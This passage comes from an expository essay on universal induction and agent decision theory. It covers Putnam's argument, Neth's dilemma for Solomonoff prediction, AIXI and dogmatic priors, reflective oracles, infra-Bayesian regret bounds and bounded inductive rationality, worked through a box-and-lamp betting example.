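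His proof is another diagonal argument. If a program could approximate the prior's conditional probabilities from below, we could use it to build a sequence. We would write 1s until the program shows that the probability of another 1 is above one half. This must happen, since the sequence of all 1s is computable and the prior learns it. We would then write a 0, continue with 1s until the program shows the same thing again, write another 0, and so on. The resulting sequence would be computable, but the prior would give each of its infinitely many 0s a probability below one half. This contradicts the fact that the prior learns every computable sequence.

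If we relax the standard again to allow all limit-computable predictors, Putnam's original construction, given a halting oracle, defeats any limit-computable predictor that is supposed to match all the others. Sterkenburg shows that the same argument applies at every higher level of the hierarchy. In *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, he also examines the general strategy for avoiding Putnam's argument, and rejects the suggestion that the universal prior is a good compromise between the two conditions, because it fails to meet one and exceeds the other. If both conditions are required, there is no universal prediction method.

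### An opponent that simulates the predictor

An opponent can also defeat the universal prior in the way Putnam's sequence defeats a computable predictor. Dai imagines a being with a hypercomputer, a machine that can compute uncomputable functions. The being simulates the universal prior and always outputs the bit to which the prior assigns the lower probability. Anyone who uses the prior to guess the next bit, by choosing the more probable one, is therefore wrong at every step.

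A program that always guesses 0 can then do much better. It is right whenever the prior guesses 1, which must happen infinitely often. Otherwise, the prior would always guess 0 from some point on, so the opponent would produce only 1s, and the prior would soon learn to guess 1. The program's lead in correct guesses therefore grows without limit.

Yudkowsky replied that the guarantee concerns probabilities, not numbers of correct guesses. He expected the prior's probabilities to approach one half, so that it would lose only finitely more in total than a program that treats the bits as coin tosses. The bound on total loss confirms this. The coin-tossing program loses exactly one bit per step. The prior gives the actual bit a probability of at most one half, so it loses at least one bit per step, but its total loss can exceed the program's by only a constant. Its excess loss per step must therefore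 shrink to zero, so the probability it gives the actual bit must approach one half.

The prior's prediction of this opponent is wrong at every step, but its probabilities get closer and closer to one half. The guesses fail because the agent has to turn these nearly even probabilities into definite guesses. An agent that chose by tossing a coin would be right about half the time.

Yudkowsky also doubted that it was fair to test the predictor against a strictly more powerful opponent. Dai accepted the bound on log loss, but only if the competing program is not allowed to express its beliefs in uncomputable notation. His example uses the *busy beaver* numbers, where BB(n) is the largest number that a halting machine with n states can produce. Someone might give the next symbol a 1/BB(100) chance of being 0 and be offered BB(101) for guessing 0 correctly. They could see that the bet is favourable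 without computing either number.

The bound still applies to a single belief involving BB(100), because BB(100) is a particular whole number and the 100-state machine that produces it is a fairly short program. But a forecaster who used BB(n) on day n would not be computable, so the bound would not apply. The example also shows that a small loss in bits can mean a very large loss in payoff if payoffs are unbounded.

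### Neth's dilemma

Critics object that the prior in Solomonoff's method depends on an arbitrary choice of universal machine and that it cannot be computed. Defenders usually answer these objections separately, but Neth (2022) argues in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* that the two answers conflict.

The choice of machine matters because it determines which programs are short. In one programming language, "print 0 forever" may take 10 bits and "print ten 0s, then 1s forever" 30 bits. In another, the lengths may be reversed. After ten 0s, an agent that considers only these two hypotheses favours another 0 by about a million to one with the first language, and a 1 by the same odds with the second. Neth calls the second kind of machine "gruesome", after Nelson Goodman's artificial colour "grue", which applies to green things that have already been observed and blue things that have not.

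The usual answer is that these differences disappear with enough data. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) holds that the choice of machine matters only for short sequences, and that an agent can reduce its effect by putting existing scientific knowledge at the start of its data. The mathematical basis is a theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins. If two probability distributions assign probability zero to the same events, then under either distribution, the largest difference between their predictions about future events shrinks to zero with probability 1. Any two normalised universal priors meet this condition, because each gives every sequence at least a constant fraction of the probability the other gives it.

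The usual answer to the second objection is that agents can use a computable approximation, for example by limiting how long each program may run. Neth argues that such approximations are no longer guaranteed to converge. By Putnam's argument, every computable probability distribution gives probability zero to some computable sequence. Another approximation may give that sequence positive probability, in which case the theorem does not apply.

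Two agents with computable distributions can disagree more as they see more of the same data. Suppose one agent is certain that a fair coin determines every bit, while the other gives probability 1/2 to this and 1/2 to an endless string of 0s. After ten 0s, the second agent's probability that only 0s will follow is 1024/1025, while the first agent's is still zero. Each further 0 increases their disagreement, which approaches the maximum possible value of 1. Neth cites a theorem by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart that generalises this case. If one distribution gives positive probability to an event to which the other gives probability zero, it also gives positive probability to such polarisation.

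We could require all acceptable approximations to agree about which events have probability zero. They would then all exclude the same computable sequence, although the universal prior was meant to avoid excluding any computable pattern. Neth therefore thinks that defenders of the universal prior must either rely on approximations, in which case the arbitrary choice of machine may matter forever, or rely on convergence and accept a prior that no agent can use.

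One possible reply is that an agent's real probabilities could be those of the universal prior, with the approximations serving only as tools for calculating and reporting them, much as a decimal approximation stands for π. Neth grants that this would solve the problem if an agent could have an uncomputable prior. He doubts that a physical agent can, because it seems able to represent and act on only computable probabilities. The comparison with π also fails in an important way, because a program can calculate how close its approximation to π is, but no program can do this for the prior's conditional probabilities.

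Improving the approximation every day does not help, because an agent that follows a computable schedule is still a single computable predictor.

Sterkenburg doubts that "approximate the universal prior" is useful advice. For any computable predictor, we can design a universal machine that, within a given limit on time and program length, runs only that predictor. Every computable predictor therefore approximates some universal prior. To prefer one approximation over another, we need assumptions about which patterns to expect, and he recommends stating them openly.

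Neth's argument is less of a problem for subjective Bayesians, who regard a prior as an expression of a person's own assumptions and never claimed that all reasonable people must eventually agree. But the argument does limit the common claim that evidence will overwhelm differences between priors, because this happens only if people already agree about what is possible.

Part of the guarantee also holds for computable agents, because the proof of the bound on total loss works for any collection of predictors. If an agent mixes 1,000 computable predictors with equal weights, the mixture is computable, and in every environment, computable or not, its total loss is at most log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, above that of the best predictor in the collection. Putnam's construction still produces a computable sequence that defeats the mixture. The agent can add a predictor for that sequence, but another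 computable sequence defeats the new mixture.

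## How to act when the environment may not be computable

A bound on total prediction loss covers only the observations that actually arrive. That is enough for a weather forecaster, whose forecasts don't change the weather. But an agent's actions affect what it observes, so it never learns what its other options would have led to. If one of them is irreversible, the agent can't safely try it to find out.

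Suppose that in each round a box prints a bit, and no program can predict these bits better than by guessing. One step later, a lamp shows the same bit. The agent may bet on each bit before it appears. A correct bet wins 1 and a wrong one loses 3, so betting is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is above 3/4. Guessing the box's bit loses 1 a round on average, since ½ × 1 − ½ × 3 = −1. The agent should therefore decline to bet on the box and bet that the lamp will repeat the box's last bit, which always wins and earns 1 a round. If the box prints a fixed sequence such as the digits of Ω, this environment is not computable, but the best policy takes only a line or two of code.

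### Untried actions and traps

AIXI learns to predict the value of the policy it follows, but not necessarily the value of any other, so it can keep following a bad policy. Leike and Hutter (2015) show in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that for any computable policy, there is a universal prior under which AIXI keeps following that policy unless it expects almost no reward from it.

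Leike and Hutter's *dogmatic prior* can keep an agent following a given policy, such as declining every bet. With payoffs rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, a wrong bet gives 0, declining gives 0.75 and a correct bet gives 1. The dogmatic prior mixes an ordinary universal prior with an environment that matches its predictions as long as the agent declines, but sends the agent to "hell", where the reward is 0 forever, once it bets. This environment might get 99 per cent of the weight. While the agent declines, both parts make the same predictions, so no observation changes their relative weights. The agent therefore estimates that betting is worth at most about 0.01. It goes on declining as long as the expected value of declining under the ordinary prior is higher than that, even if it has watched the lamp copy a million bits.

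The dogmatic prior still gives every environment in AIXI's class a positive weight. Leike and Hutter prove that a suitable prior of this kind brings AIXI's discounted reward as close as we like to the chosen policy's in every environment, computable or not. The underlying machine is also hard to dismiss as unnatural, because with a threshold of 0.01 it needs only 7 extra bits to simulate the ordinary machine. Requiring short translations in both directions limits the bias a designer can introduce, but someone still has to choose the standard machine.

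Caring only about the next reward helps an agent in a pure prediction task, because when it expects its usual guess to be wrong, it loses nothing by trying the other one. It doesn't help here, because declining is always worth 0.75. Knowing the rules does help, because an agent that knows the payoffs, and knows that its bets have no other effects, can work out the value of a bet from its prediction of the lamp.

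An agent does not have this knowledge for every action. Suppose the room also contains a lever that either doubles all future payoffs or breaks the lamp forever. The agent can't tell which until somebody pulls the lever, so it risks losing everything if it pulls and missing a large gain if it never does.

Some standards of optimality are too weak to be useful. A policy is *Pareto optimal* if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. For any rival policy, there is an environment in this class where, once the two policies choose different actions, an agent following the original policy gets reward 1 forever and an agent following the rival gets 0.

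One could instead require the agent to eventually act optimally from whatever situation it is in. AIXI fails to do so in some computable environments because it explores too little. Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp adds periods of exploration, and the average gap between its value and the best available value shrinks to zero. But an agent can also close this gap by falling into a trap, where every action is equally bad and therefore optimal. BayesExp must also take actions to which it assigns a very high probability of disaster. A better guarantee requires an assumption about the environment. For example, in Markov decision processes where the agent can always recover from its mistakes, a Bayesian agent whose effective horizon grows without limit learns to act optimally.

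### Keeping the universal prior

The simplest proposal is to keep the universal prior and base every bet on its predictions. By the result on selected bits, the normalised prior's probability that the lamp will repeat the box's last bit tends to 1, whatever the box prints. If the agent knows the payoffs and knows that betting has no side effects, it therefore bets correctly on the lamp in all but finitely many rounds.

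If the box prints the digits of Ω, the prior's total loss on the lamp is also bounded, so the agent can miss only a limited number of rounds. The prior loses at least 0.415 bits each time it gives the lamp's bit a probability below 3/4, so a total loss of 100 bits allows at most 240 such rounds.

The box is harder. If fair coin tosses produce its bits, the prior's probabilities converge to one half with probability 1, and the agent eventually stops betting on it. For a fixed sequence, the bound on total loss doesn't guarantee this. Suppose the agent sometimes gives one bit a probability of 3/4 and is right 63 per cent of the time. Its log loss is the same as if it had said one half each time, but if it takes bets that barely break even at 3/4, it loses about 0.48 a bet.

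A deeper problem arises when the agent is part of the world it predicts. AIXI treats its actions as inputs from outside the world, like those of a person playing a video game. But a real agent runs on hardware that obeys the same laws as everything else. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) studies *joint AIXI*, a variant that applies the universal prior to the whole sequence of actions and observations.

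In this model, the agent treats an action it is considering as evidence about the world. Suppose two hypotheses are equally probable, and the agent has a 90 per cent chance of betting under the first and a 10 per cent chance under the second. When the agent evaluates a bet, the odds shift to nine to one in favour of the first hypothesis, which also changes the agent's prediction of what will follow the bet.

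The agent's own choices are also harder to compute than anything in its prior, so it may have no hypothesis that describes them correctly. Wyeth and Hutter therefore allow any sequence of actions, including the worst possible one. They consider an environment in which each observation copies the action just taken, as in the lamp example but with the agent's actions in place of the box. For some sequences of actions, the probability that joint AIXI's model gives to the observations tends to zero. Ordinary AIXI's probability stays above a fixed positive number because the copying environment is one of its hypotheses.

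As in the result on selected bits, normalising the prior fixes this problem for deterministic computable environments, whatever actions the agent takes. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the fix extends to environments that involve chance, but the question is open. They also point out that joint AIXI might never choose the harmful sequences of actions, so nobody knows whether it behaves badly in reasonable environments.

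The repair also covers the lamp, but it applies only to histories that occur, so an agent that has never placed a bet has no guarantee of predicting a bet's payoff correctly. The proposal therefore works for the lamp if the agent knows the rules, and for the box if the bits are like coin tosses. It also requires a prior that no agent can compute, and Putnam's argument shows that any computable substitute excludes some computable patterns.

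### Hypotheses about equally powerful agents

The box may contain another agent that predicts our agent's guesses and prints the opposite. If this opponent is as powerful as AIXI, the universal prior generally contains no correct description of it. Game theorists say that a player's prior contains a *grain of truth* if it gives positive probability to the policies the other players actually use. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that, in infinitely repeated games, players who choose optimally given such priors eventually play an approximate *Nash equilibrium*, in which no player can gain much by changing only their own policy.

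It is hard to find a large class of policies with this property. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives an example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. The example starts with the class of all policies that cooperate until some fixed step or until the opponent defects, and defect from then on. Whatever a player believes about which of these policies the opponent follows, the best response is also in the class. But if we add "tit for tat", which copies the opponent's last move, the best response may fall outside the class. Adding that response can require adding more policies, and so on.

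Their solution uses a *reflective oracle*, the kind of oracle that appeared in the procrastination paradox. *Reflective Oracles* (2015) introduced this kind of oracle, which answers questions about machines that may themselves consult it. A query consists of a machine, an input and a fraction p. The oracle must answer yes if the machine outputs 1 with probability above p, and no if the machine outputs 0 with probability above 1 − p. Otherwise, it may give either answer or choose at random.

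This freedom to randomise avoids the usual paradox. Suppose the opponent queries the oracle about whether the opponent itself will print 1 with probability above one half, then prints 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle always answered yes, the opponent would always print 0, so the answer would be wrong. Always answering no fails in the same way. The only consistent oracle answers yes half the time, so the opponent prints 0 and 1 with equal probability.

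Leike and colleagues take as hypotheses all environments that a machine with a fixed reflective oracle can compute. The oracle also assigns any missing probability, so every hypothesis makes complete predictions. The class contains every computable environment, a weighted mixture of its own members, and the policy that is optimal under that mixture. An agent that follows this policy can therefore give positive probability to a world that contains other agents like itself.

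A reflective oracle does not need to solve the halting problem. Leike and colleagues construct a limit-computable one by searching a tree of approximate answers. At level k, the program chooses rough answers to the first k queries and checks them for consistency by running the machines for k steps. If it can't extend its answers to the next level, it goes back and tries others. Each level has only finitely many options, so the program eventually stops revising each answer.

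The oracle also removes the difficulty with ties. To choose between two actions, the agent asks the oracle about a machine that outputs 1 with probability above one half exactly when the first action is better. If the actions are equally good, any answer is acceptable, so the agent never has to recognise the tie. Exactly optimal policies are therefore limit-computable if the agent may randomise, whereas the general method for exact AIXI needs a halting oracle.

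If the box contains the opponent described above, this agent's hypotheses include the true environment. It learns that each bit from the box has a probability of one half and that the lamp always copies it. If it also knows the rules of betting, it chooses correctly. The guarantee doesn't cover every non-computable box. Leike and colleagues show that no single program can decide halting with every reflective oracle, so the agent's hypotheses may not include a box that prints halting answers. For such a box, the agent still has a bound on its total log loss, but no guarantee that it learns the true probabilities.

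Dogmatic priors also remain possible. Leike and colleagues describe two agents playing *matching pennies*, in which the first wins if both show the same side of a coin and the second wins if the sides differ. The first repeats heads, heads, tails forever and the second always plays heads, so the first wins two thirds of the rounds and the second wins one third. Each could win every round by changing its policy, but doesn't try because its prior makes it expect that deviating would lead to hell, where it would never receive reward again.

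An agent can avoid this with *Thompson sampling*. It picks an environment at random according to its current beliefs, acts for some time as if that environment were the true one, and then picks again. If every agent does this, their play approaches an approximate equilibrium in any computable environment they share, even if they don't know its rules. But this method requires exploration, which may lead an agent into a trap.

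A follow-up, *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), uses the same method to construct an agent with consistent beliefs about its own future policy. Wyeth and Hutter consider reflective oracles an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach to agents that are part of their world. Their main reservation is that the resulting agent still has unlimited computing power.

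### Hypotheses that leave some facts open

"The lamp repeats the box" is true, simple and enough to determine the best policy, but it is not an ordinary probabilistic hypothesis because it assigns no probabilities to the box's bits. Vanessa Kosoy's *infra-Bayesianism* allows such hypotheses. According to *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, it is meant to handle agents that do not or cannot consider the true environment possible when they start learning.

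In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy (2025) define a hypothesis as a rule that gives, for each action, a convex set of probability distributions over observations, meaning a set that contains every mixture of its members. In each round, the environment may use any distribution in the set for the chosen action, and its choice may depend on everything that has happened so far. The environment need not follow any program. A hypothesis is true if the environment never goes outside these sets, so several hypotheses can be true at once. Their example is a household robot that can describe its own movements with ordinary probabilities but can only state limits on what people might do.

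The agent values an action by its lowest expected reward over the set. In the example, we can treat one bit from the box and its copy on the lamp as a single round, and the agent's action as a plan for both bets. Under the hypothesis that the lamp repeats the box, a correct bet on the lamp is always worth 1. Declining to bet on the box is worth 0, while betting on it is worth −3 in the worst case, because the box may print the other bit. The best plan is therefore to decline the box and bet that the lamp will repeat its bit, which guarantees a value of 1 per round.

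The agent doesn't know in advance which hypothesis is true. For a true hypothesis, Appel and Kosoy define *regret* as the best guaranteed reward per round times the number of rounds, minus the agent's expected total reward. They look for an algorithm whose regret is small compared with the number of rounds, for every hypothesis in its class and every environment consistent with that hypothesis.

Their algorithm makes predictions with a betting market. Each hypothesis has a bettor that tends to profit if the hypothesis is true and the market's probabilities violate it. The market sets its probabilities so that the bettors' total wealth never changes. No bettor can win more than that total, so the violations are limited, however many rounds there are. With 1,000 hypotheses, the total error relative to a true hypothesis is at most about 12 with 99 per cent probability, where each round can contribute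 at most 1.

A market that is accurate in this sense can still overestimate rewards. Suppose a true hypothesis guarantees a reward of at least 0.7 for some action, the action always gives 0.8, and the market keeps predicting 0.9. The prediction is consistent with the hypothesis but too high. Appel and Kosoy therefore add a pessimistic bettor that profits whenever the market overestimates rewards.

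To turn predictions into decisions, the algorithm looks for actions that would either do well under every hypothesis it can't yet distinguish from its predictions or help to distinguish them. The *decision-estimation coefficient* measures how hard this is for a given class of hypotheses. For robust versions of Markov decision processes, Appel and Kosoy obtain a regret bound that grows roughly as the square root of the number of episodes, whereas the best earlier bound grew as the 2/3 power. With a thousand times as many episodes, the bound on average regret per episode falls by a factor of about 32 instead of 10.

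Appel and Kosoy argue that an agent that always prepares for the worst can still take good opportunities, because it must have low regret for every true hypothesis, including the most favourable one. Suppose the box prints a 1 with probability 0.9 in every round. If the class contains the hypothesis "the lamp repeats the box, and the box prints a 1 with probability at least 0.9", the guaranteed value under that hypothesis is 1 + 0.9 − 0.3 = 1.6 a round. An agent with low regret must earn about that much on average, so it has to learn to bet on the box. It stays cautious only about facts that none of its true hypotheses settle.

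This is a good answer only if the class is rich enough. Suppose a wrong bet loses 0.5 instead of 3 and the box is a fair coin. Betting on the box would then earn 0.25 a round on average, but an agent whose only hypothesis is that the lamp repeats the box would still decline. An agent that averaged over the set, giving both bits equal probability, would bet. But if the box contained an opponent that always printed the opposite of the bit the agent bet on, the averaging agent would lose 0.5 every round, while the agent that declined would lose nothing.

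In *14 - Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), an episode of his podcast AXRP, Daniel Filan discusses a similar case with Kosoy, in which the agent has a hypothesis about the even bits of a sequence but not the odd ones. Filan asks what one would lose by averaging. Kosoy replies that averaging has several problems, including the technical one that it isn't clear how to average over a set in an infinite-dimensional space.

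The regret bounds also assume that each hypothesis imposes the same limits in every round, whatever the agent did earlier. This excludes the lever, because no decision can permanently reduce the guaranteed reward. At least one hypothesis in the class must also be true, although this is much easier to satisfy than requiring a complete description of the world. Appel and Kosoy's algorithm is not computationally efficient, and they leave open whether an efficient one can achieve a similar bound for robust Markov decision processes. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) relates such hypotheses to work on classifiers that may output "don't know". It contrasts this problem with a simpler one in which the learner already knows the set of distributions the environment may use.

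Infra-Bayesianism goes beyond sets of probability distributions by pairing each probabilistic component with a constant offset, as *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* explains. The offset can record the utility at stake in events that observations have ruled out, which helps keep the agent's plans consistent as it learns.

### Doing as well as rival strategies

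A fixed sequence that looks random causes a problem for infra-Bayesian hypotheses. If the box prints the bits of Ω, then "each bit has probability one half" is false, because every bit is determined. The regret bound therefore doesn't apply to this hypothesis, even though no program could show that it is false. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) avoids the problem by judging the agent against other strategies instead of asking which hypotheses are true.

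Their agent faces a sequence of decisions. Each time, it chooses an option, estimates its reward on a scale from 0 to 1, and then receives the reward. Its rivals are programs with limited running time that each recommend an option and promise a reward. The agent rejects a rival in any round where the rival promises more than the agent estimated.

Oesterheld and colleagues impose two conditions. First, the agent's average estimate must not exceed its average reward in the long run. Second, if the agent rejects a rival infinitely often, tests must justify this. A test is a round in which the agent takes the rival's recommended option. The total reward in these tests, minus the total the rival promised in them, must fall without limit over the rounds in which the agent rejects the rival.

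In the example, let the agent decide separately about the box and the lamp, with the rescaled payoffs of 0, 0.75 and 1. For the lamp, one rival recommends betting that it will repeat the box's last bit and promises 1. For the box, the same rival recommends declining and promises 0.75. Following its recommendations always yields the promised reward, so the agent can reject it only finitely often. The agent's estimates and rewards must therefore both average at least 0.875 in the long run.

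If no program, including the agent, can pick out in advance an infinite set of rounds in which the box's long-run share of 1s differs from one half, then bets on the box give only 0.5 on average and nobody can do better than 0.875 overall. The agent can reach 0.875 only if it declines the box and bets correctly on the lamp, except in a share of rounds that tends to zero. It may still make infinitely many mistakes.

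The same theory covers the more favorable stakes, where a wrong bet loses only 0.5. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if an option's payoffs are unpredictable in this sense and have a computable average, the agent learns to earn at least that average. It would therefore accept the bets on the box and gain about 0.25 a round, even if the box printed a fixed sequence. In their example, an agent chooses between a known payoff and a payoff equal to a distant binary digit of π. A logically perfect agent would calculate the digit, but an agent that can't should value it at one half.

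Another example is a self-referential offer with two options. The first gives a certain reward of 1/2. The second gives 1 if the agent's program would choose the first option, and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew the value of both options would also know its own choice, and would then prefer the other option. The theory avoids this contradiction because it never defines the rewards of options the agent doesn't take. The agent learns that it gets 0 whenever it chooses the second option, and settles on the first in almost all rounds.

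A program can satisfy these conditions by holding an auction among the rivals. The highest bidder chooses the option, pays what it promised and receives the reward, and no rival can bid more than it has. The rival that bets on the lamp pays 1 and gets 1 back each time. A rival that promises 0.9 from the box loses 0.4 on average each time it wins, and soon can't cover its bids. Each rival also receives an allowance that adds up to infinity, so it can always try again later, but the total paid out per round shrinks to zero. The agent must be slightly more powerful than its rivals, since Oesterheld and colleagues show that in general it can't belong to the same class of computable functions as they do.

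The theory gives the right choices in the example with a computable agent and without assuming that any hypothesis is true. However, its guarantees hold only in the limit, so the agent can still make any finite number of bad bets. The agent also maximises only the current reward, which makes the lever dangerous. Suppose a rival always recommends pulling the lever when the agent would otherwise decline the box, and promises a reward of 1. That exceeds the agent's estimate of 0.75, so the agent must keep testing the rival or accept its advice. If the first pull breaks the lamp forever, the agent can still satisfy both conditions afterwards, because they only compare it with rivals that face the same broken lamp.

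The conditions also don't fully determine how two such agents will behave when they meet. In a repeated game, they can settle on almost any pattern of play that gives each more than it could guarantee with a fixed action. This includes cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, but also many less attractive outcomes.

### Letting preferences decide which worlds count

An agent needs weights for different worlds to compare policies. The remaining proposal is that these weights could represent how much the agent cares about each world, rather than how likely each world is.

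The post *Anatomy of Multiversal Utility Functions* starts from a bounded utility function on all infinite binary sequences, each of which encodes a possible universe, and weights the sequences by Solomonoff's prior. The agent chooses the policy with the highest expected utility under these original weights, which it never updates. In the post's example, an agent wants "gliders", small moving patterns in a simulated grid called the Game of Life. The post extends the agent's utility function to other universes by assigning higher utility to those with regions that obey the game's rules and contain gliders. The agent can then pursue its goal without assuming that its universe is a Game of Life.

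The post excludes the button preference by requiring utility to be *upper semicontinuous*, which means that a history can't be worth less than the limit of the utilities of histories that agree with it for longer and longer. The button preference fails this condition because a press has full utility however late it comes. The preference that nobody ever press a dangerous button meets the condition, although it isn't continuous either. Over binary sequences, the condition ensures that a best history exists.

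The comments on the post return to the alien device that seems to answer halting questions. When a commenter asks for a prior that covers uncomputable universes, the author replies that a computable agent can't directly evaluate such hypotheses. If the device agreed with every halting claim that the standard axioms of set theory can prove or refute, the simplest explanation would be that it searches for proofs from those axioms. The commenter answers that a device based on any one theory would fail to answer some questions. With enough tests, a genuine halting oracle should become the more probable explanation, unless we gave it a prior probability of zero.

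A theorem mentioned in the post limits what such tests can achieve. Suppose a program reads an infinite sequence and repeatedly outputs a probability that the sequence is x. If these probabilities tend to 1 when the sequence is x and to 0 when it is any other sequence, then x is computable.

No program can learn to recognise that a box prints one particular uncomputable sequence x and no other. One proof supposes that a program could, so that from some step N on its reports for x stay above one half, while for every other sequence they drop below one half at some point after N. To find the first bit of x, a second program can search for evidence that all sequences beginning with 0, or all those beginning with 1, receive such a low report. By compactness, a finite search is enough to eliminate the wrong bit. The same method gives each later bit, so x would be computable, which is a contradiction.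 A program can still learn partial descriptions, such as that the lamp repeats the box, which is all the agent needs here.

The theorem restricts beliefs that rest on tests, so it does not restrict preferences, which need no test. On one view considered in the post, only the product of a world's weight and its utility has meaning, so a world with weight 1/2 and utility 2 affects decisions exactly as much as one with weight 1/4 and utility 4. Changing the universal machine, on this view, amounts to changing what the agent wants. The commenter suggests a weaker reading, in which Solomonoff's weights only limit how much a finite being can care about each universe. On either view, a designer could decide that certain uncomputable worlds matter.

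These weights also affect how much the agent cares about the distant future. A later part of one universe is also the beginning of another, whose program needs extra bits to specify the starting time. The number 10¹⁰⁰ has a short description, but a typical number of that size takes about 332 bits. An agent that cares only about the beginnings of universes therefore still gives step 10¹⁰⁰ some weight, far more than it gives most steps of similar size. The author accepts this because, without some penalty for remote places, observers who arise there by chance would dominate the total. The commenter agrees that some penalty is needed, but sees no reason to care more about a time because its number is easy to describe.

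In the box example, the result depends entirely on the agent's weights. An agent that gives equal weight to worlds where the box's next bit is 0 and worlds where it is 1, and values money equally in both, declines to bet on the box. It bets on the lamp if it gives little weight to worlds where the lamp stops copying. If the agent instead cares four times as much, in every round, about the worlds where the box's next bit is 1, it always bets on 1, because with weights of 4 and 1 the bet is worth 4 × 1 − 1 × 3 = 1. If half the bits are 1s, it loses 1 a round on average.

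The agent need not change its mind however often it loses, because it never claimed that 1s were more likely. It can accept that it is losing money in this world and still prefer its policy because of the worlds it cares about more. A designer who wants the agent to do well in the actual world, whatever that turns out to be, needs some other reason for choosing the weights.
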